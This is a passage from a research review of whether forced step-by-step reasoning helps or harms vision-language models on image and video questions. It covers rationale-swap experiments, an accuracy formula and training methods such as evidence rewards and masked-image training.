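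The formula alone doesn't predict that forced reasoning lowers accuracy. Suppose a rationale without mistakes always leads to the right answer, and any other leads to a random guess among four options. With e = 0.05 and five steps, accuracy would be 0.774 + 0.226/4 = 83%, far above the 59% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored by answering directly. e would have to be 0.18 or 0.19 to match the 52% to 53% that the model scored with forced reasoning. Fan and colleagues suggest error propagation as a possible cause of the loss, but they did not classify the mistakes in their rationales, so the real error rate is unknown.

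The assumption that errors are independent across steps is also doubtful. Suppose a model misreads something in 5% of videos, repeats the misreading in all five steps, and makes no other mistakes. Each step is still wrong 5% of the time, but 95% of the rationales are free of mistakes, not the 77% that independence would imply. Ma and colleagues found that models given still images often repeat an earlier observation instead of making a new one, so this kind of dependence is probably common.

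The formula also doesn't allow for harmless mistakes, such as getting an apron's colour wrong when the question is about garlic. Luo and colleagues overstate the difficulty of recovering from a relevant mistake when they argue that it is nearly impossible because the model cannot revise what it has written. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on still images, models often answered correctly despite a planted false sentence, although Zhu and colleagues found that explicit corrections were rare on video.

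Length alone can't predict how much harm a rationale does. If every step carried the same risk, longer rationales should do more harm, but in Fan and colleagues' experiment, the 32B model lost 2.3 to 5.3 points and the 7B model lost 5.8 to 7.3, even though the 32B model's rationales were 2.2 times as long. This doesn't refute the formula, because the two losses may not really differ and the larger model may make fewer mistakes per claim. If its rationales contained 2.2 times as many claims, an error rate of 2.3% per claim would make them as reliable as the smaller model's at 5%.

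### Is it the length, the image or the words?

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested several explanations separately on still images. The study covers 15 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and six closed ones. It uses two-option questions about position, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Zhang measured direct answering in the open models by comparing the probabilities of the two option letters immediately after the question. For forced reasoning, the model first wrote up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step", and Zhang then compared the same two probabilities. Comparing probabilities always yields a letter, so unreadable responses can't distort the results as they did in the video experiment.

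On 2,850 questions, forced reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of the eight models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised one model's by 2.5. To test whether length was responsible, Zhang replaced the rationale with neutral text of the same length. This filler lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points when it was in the same reply as the answer, because it changed how readily the models chose one letter over the other. When Zhang ended the reply after the filler and had the models give the letter in a new reply, every model came within 2.3 points of its direct accuracy. Real rationales still lowered accuracy after the same change. Zhang's test is close to the control that Fan and colleagues proposed for video but did not run.

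Forgetting the image doesn't explain the loss either. Showing the image again after the rationale recovered at most 0.8 points, as did restating the question, and doing both recovered at most 1.5. Luo and colleagues attribute drift partly to the text overwhelming the visual information as it grows, but they didn't measure this effect. Zhang's result counts against that explanation, at least for short rationales about single images.

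Some of the loss came from an unusual set of drawn scenes in which the front shape was always larger, so a model answering directly could rely on size. Without those scenes, three of the eight models lost accuracy significantly and one gained.

Zhang also measured the probability of the correct option after every sentence, on questions that models got right only when they answered directly. Two to three sentences before the answer turned wrong, the probability averaged 0.73. It then fell below 0.5 at a single sentence and stayed below it. Zhang chose these sentences because the probability fell there, so the fall alone is not evidence that they caused the error. But in the scenes with size as a clue, two AI judges found that 88.0% of these sentences contradicted the image, compared with 9.4% of sentences at similar positions in rationales that ended correctly. For these questions, one false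 claim explains the failure better than a gradual build-up of small errors.

### From a written claim to a wrong answer

Across three sets of drawn scenes, seven models with up to 8 billion parameters answered 3,014 questions correctly when answering directly but incorrectly when they wrote a rationale first. In 57% of these cases, the rationale's last statement about position before the conclusion was false. In another 24%, that statement was true but the model still chose the wrong option. The remaining rationales contained no such statement. Writing a rationale also corrected 2,502 answers, so accuracy over all 19,817 answers fell by only 2.6 points, which shows that a small average change can hide thousands of changed answers.

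The visual information was sometimes present in a model even when its statements were false. Zhang trained a simple classifier on the numbers that three of these models compute as they write the word for a spatial relation. The classifier recovered the true order of the shapes with 88% to 93% balanced accuracy, including when the model was writing the wrong order. However, shifting those numbers in the direction the classifier had found did not improve accuracy overall, so the information may be present in a form that the model doesn't use.

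Writing a rationale also changes which visual clues affect the answer. When answering directly, many models relied on a shortcut, treating the lower of two objects as the closer one. Forced reasoning weakened this shortcut in all 13 open models tested for it. That helps when the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but writing a rationale can weaken reliable clues too. In the scenes where the larger shape was always in front, it lowered the scores of five of the seven smaller models by 8.4 to 25.8 points.

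Once a rationale states a claim, the image has little further influence on the answer. Zhang showed this with fixed-rationale swaps. Zhang removed the rationale's conclusion and required the model to answer with a letter immediately, whereas VisualSwap let the model continue writing after the swap. The image effect is the share of answers that choose the original image's correct option before the swap, minus the share that choose it afterward. It is 100 points if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the image makes no difference.

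| Images | Image effect, direct | Image effect, old rationale kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored photographs, mean of seven models | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Photographed objects pasted in the opposite order, mean of seven models | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Drawn shapes in the opposite order, range over seven models | 3.0 to 76.5 | 2.0 to 8.9 |

The clearest case is the mirrored photographs, which swap left and right but still look natural. The models' answers usually reflected the swap when they answered directly, but almost never when they were given the rationale written for the original photograph. In 125 cases that rationale was wrong about the original photograph, and showing the models the original never led them to correct the error.

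Some of the old rationale's influence may come from fragments of the conclusion left in its text. When Zhang removed these fragments more strictly from the drawn-shape rationales, the image effect in Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.1 to 24.2 points, still below the 92.8 points when the model answered directly.

Most of the true statements that led to wrong answers involved a change of viewpoint. After writing that F is in front of K, a model may answer "no" to "Is K behind F?" The models made such mistakes on 29.5% of questions that reversed the written statement, but on only 2.4% of those that repeated its form. Molmo-7B-D made many of these errors, and they account for 61% of its losses.

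### When does writing pay?

These results lead to a simple rule. Let D be accuracy when answering directly and W the share of rationales whose statement about position is true. Let a be the share of answers that agree with a true statement, and b the share that agree with a false one. With two options, a model that rejects a false statement picks the right answer, so accuracy with forced reasoning is

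C = aW + (1 − b)(1 − W).

Subtracting D and rearranging gives

C − D = (W − D) − [(1 − a)W − (1 − b)(1 − W)].

The first part compares what the model writes with what it would have answered directly. The square bracket is the net loss from the answer step, meaning the right answers lost when the model misreads true statements minus those gained when it rejects false ones. Reasoning helps when the model's written claims are more accurate than its direct answers by more than this loss.

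Zhang's results on drawn scenes include examples of each outcome. The numbers cover questions where the rationale stated a position. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Model and scenes | Direct accuracy | True written claims | Gain from writing | Effect of the answer step | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, balanced clues | 64.5% | 76.9% | +12.4 | −6.3 | +6.1 |
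| Molmo-7B-D, balanced clues | 88.1% | 93.0% | +5.0 | −17.4 | −12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, balanced clues | 96.3% | 90.6% | −5.7 | −0.1 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, size as a clue | 83.0% | 61.5% | −21.5 | +0.7 | −20.8 |

Molmo-7B-D's claims were more accurate than its direct answers, but it misread so many of its claims that using them lowered its accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B read its claims almost perfectly, but they were less accurate than its direct answers.

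The formula does not include input dependence. A rationale can change completely with the video and still lower accuracy if its claims about the decisive detail are less accurate than the model's answer would have been without a rationale.

The equation must hold for any set of two-option answers, so a good fit to the data is not evidence for it. A more useful finding is that the accuracy lost at the answer step was close to zero on most tests that used photographs and asked which object was closer. On those tests, W − D alone matched the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average across 13 combinations of model and benchmark, where the changes ranged from −23.0 to +3.0 points. But W is known only after the model has written its rationales and someone has checked them, so the rule explains results better than it predicts them.

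### Closed models that follow the new image

Zhang ran a similar swap on six closed models, using 150 drawn scenes made hard to read with blur, low contrast and slight overlaps. Each model received its own earlier rationale, without the conclusion, as its previous reply. A new user message then showed either the original or the swapped image and asked only for the option letter. The table gives the image effect in points.

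| Model | Old rationale kept | New rationale for each image | Hidden reasoning before the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 | For every swapped image |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | For 145 of 150 swapped images |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 92.0 | 95.3 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1.3 | 58.0 | Off |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7 | 21.3 | Off |
| HY4 | 4.1 | 44.0 | Off, with a few exceptions |

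Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new image about as well as when they wrote a new rationale for it. The other three behaved like the open models. But this comparison can't separate differences between the models from the effect of hidden reasoning. Zhang used the lowest reasoning setting that each interface accepted, which did not turn reasoning off in Claude or GPT. The first three models may be better trained for this situation, or they may have had a chance to reason again before answering.

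The evidence from GPT-6-Astra on this question is mixed. On an easier set of scenes, it followed the image in all 59 pairs where it used no hidden reasoning. On the hard scenes, there were only five such pairs, and in all five it gave the same answer to both images. The model decided when to reason, so neither group is a fair sample.

A model can also follow a changed image without correcting an old mistake, because looking again helps only if the second look is more accurate than the first. In 17 hard scenes, Claude's rationale had been wrong about the original image. The image effect in those scenes was −52.9 points, so Claude's answers changed with the image but in the wrong direction. This could happen if Claude misread both versions in the same way.

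Writing out a rationale did these models little harm, changing their accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.9 points on the full set of 576 hard questions. However, the models often used hidden reasoning when answering directly, so this test compares visible plus hidden reasoning with hidden reasoning alone.

### How much carries over to video?

The closest evidence comes from Zhang's test of six models on VSI-Bench and MindCube-Tiny, two benchmarks about spaces seen in several images. When a rationale made a false claim, 87.6% to 95.9% of answers followed it. Yet forced reasoning changed average accuracy by only −0.6 points on one benchmark and +0.1 on the other. Models therefore seem to follow written claims beyond single-image tasks too, but this needn't lower overall accuracy.

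Video-MME differs from these tests in ways that affect the rule. Its questions have four options, so a model that rejects a false claim still has to choose among the other three. Counting or ordering events can also require several correct claims, which makes Luo and colleagues' product of probabilities more relevant than it is for a single spatial relation. If the sampled frames miss the moment that determines the answer, even a true description of those frames won't include it.

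Fan and colleagues did not check the claims in their rationales against the videos, so W is unknown for their experiment. The 7B model's loss could reflect a drop in accuracy between seeing the video and writing the rationale, but it could also reflect frequent misreading of true claims.

### Rewarding rationales that mention the evidence

Changing the inference procedure has not been enough to make rationales help on still images. Zhang tried asking models to describe the scene first, having them fill in a structured form, and replacing any sentence that turned a model away from its direct answer. None beat direct answering on average across the datasets where it was tested or, where Zhang checked, on new data. Replacing sentences recovered 9.8 to 21.8 points in the six cases where forced reasoning had significantly hurt performance, but mainly by restoring the direct answer.

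Luo and colleagues instead changed the training by adding a reward they call the Visual Evidence Reward. They first gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL each training question with its correct answer and had it list the visual details that supported the answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on written rationales, followed by reinforcement learning in which it produced eight responses to each question. A separate language model compared each rationale with the list. A response received a bonus of 0.3 if its rationale used the listed details and its answer was correct.

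Across ten video benchmarks, the resulting model, Video-VER, scored on average about 4 points higher than the original model with forced reasoning, but only 1.7 points higher than the original model answering directly. On Video-MME, it gained 4.6 points over forced reasoning and 0.1 over direct answering. Most of the improvement therefore came from recovering the accuracy the original model lost when forced to reason. The gains over direct answering were larger on VideoMMMU (5.4 points) and EventHallusion (5.5 points).

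Luo and colleagues compared lists written for each question with general descriptions of the video, and the specific lists did better on nine of the ten benchmarks, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. But they didn't compare the same training with and without the reward, so some of the gain may come from the other stages rather than the reward.

Video-VER raised accuracy, but no swap or masking test established why, so it is still unclear whether the answers depend on the evidence. The judge receives only text, and the list it uses comes from a model that may have included details that are not in the video.

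### Training on altered images and videos

Training can also include cases where the evidence is missing. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 100,000 still images. Each question came with three versions of its image: the original, one with the relevant regions masked, and one with irrelevant regions masked. When the relevant regions were masked, the right response was "unknown". Training penalised any other answer, and penalised the originally correct answer most, since the model could only have guessed it. When irrelevant regions were masked, the original answer remained correct, so the model couldn't learn to say "unknown" whenever it saw a mask.

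The training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.1% on VQAv2, a general benchmark, and from 53.2% to 63.9% on GQA, which tests relations between objects. Xu and colleagues also tested dependence on the image more directly, using 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. The trained model declined to answer 64.1% of the time when a mask hid the evidence and 61.4% of the time when another image replaced the original. DeepEyes, the zooming model discussed earlier, declined 33.1% of the time with the mask and 40.3% with the replacement image.

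The second figure is useful because a replacement image contains no mask that could reveal the test. The model still answered more than a third of the questions without the evidence, and Xu and colleagues report no matching rate for the model before training. A model can also score well here by declining too readily, but this model's higher accuracy on intact images makes that explanation less likely. The result is direct evidence that the model depends more on the image after training, but it doesn't show that the answer comes from the written reasoning. The study leaves video for future work.

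Poppi and colleagues trained models on the generated clips described earlier, which share a starting frame. The 26,167 training pairs concern either which action a clip shows or the order of several actions. One part of the training teaches the model to prefer a true answer over a false one for the same video. The other keeps the answer A fixed and compares two videos, with the loss

−log σ(β[r(V⁺, A) − r(V⁻, A)]).

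As before, V⁺ fits the answer and V⁻ doesn't. The score r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the answer is than it was in the original model. The constant β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is smallest when training has raised the answer's probability much more for V⁺ than for V⁻, so it directly discourages giving both videos the same answer.

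On held-out questions of the same kind, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy improved from 57.8% to 66.2%. Training only on true and false answers raised accuracy to 63.9%, so comparing videos added 2.3 points. The largest gain was in listing actions in order, from 16.5% to 43.8%. But accuracy on Video-MME barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.5%. Video-MME questions may rarely require the distinctions that the training improved.

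Because the clips share starting frames, the setting doesn't reveal which action follows. This makes the held-out gains better evidence that the model depends on the video than a gain on an ordinary benchmark. But Poppi and colleagues report accuracy, not how often a model correctly changes its answer when the video changes, and they acknowledge that flaws in the generated clips could give away some answers. They also did not test whether the training improved rationales.

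A stricter test would require correct answers for both videos in a pair. In *Taming Hallucinations* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B without special training answered 91.7% of questions about real videos correctly, but only 59.9% about altered versions, and it got both right in 52.8% of pairs. The 32-billion-parameter version did better on the real videos, at 95.2%, but slightly worse on pairs, at 51.3%.

The vision encoder can limit what training achieves. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares models on 1,350 questions whose correct answer changes when the video runs backwards. A 2-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to both versions 49.4% of the time with SigLIP, an encoder designed for still images, and 40.1% of the time with V-JEPA, one designed for video. Again, this measures whether the answers depend on the video's direction, not whether the rationales do.

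### Training the answer step

Zhang's own repair targets the step where the model turns its rationale into an answer. In a pilot with Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang gave the model its own rationales with the conclusions removed and trained it only to choose the correct letter for the image shown. The 5,040 training examples all used drawn scenes. In one version, each rationale appeared with the image it described, and 13.3% of the rationales were wrong about that image. In the other, each rationale appeared once with its own image and once with the opposite one, so the rationale contradicted the image in about half the examples.

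| Measure | Before training | Trained on matching images | Trained on matching and opposite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect with old rationale, mirrored photographs | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Image effect with old rationale, pasted objects | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Direct accuracy on natural images | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Forced minus direct accuracy, in points | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Answers following the old rationale with a grey image, mirrored-photograph questions | 100.0% | 95.9% | 57.1% |

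This repair made answers depend on the image. Training on drawings also transferred to photographs, although the training had included the same kind of left-or-right question. Adding deliberately mismatched images helped little, so a modest number of naturally wrong rationales was nearly enough. Both kinds of training made the model lose some correct answers. On separate test questions that it had originally answered correctly under both prompts, it kept 96.2% of its correct answers after the first kind of training and 92.8% after the second, compared with 98.9% before.

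After the training, forced reasoning was no longer worse than direct answering, but it was not better either. A model can avoid being misled by a false rationale by relying less on all rationales, but then the rationale explains less of the answer. The grey-image test checks for this by leaving the text as the only source of information. After training on matching images, the model still followed the text almost every time on the questions from the mirrored photographs. After training on both matching and opposite images, it followed the text only 57.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if it ignored the rationale and guessed.
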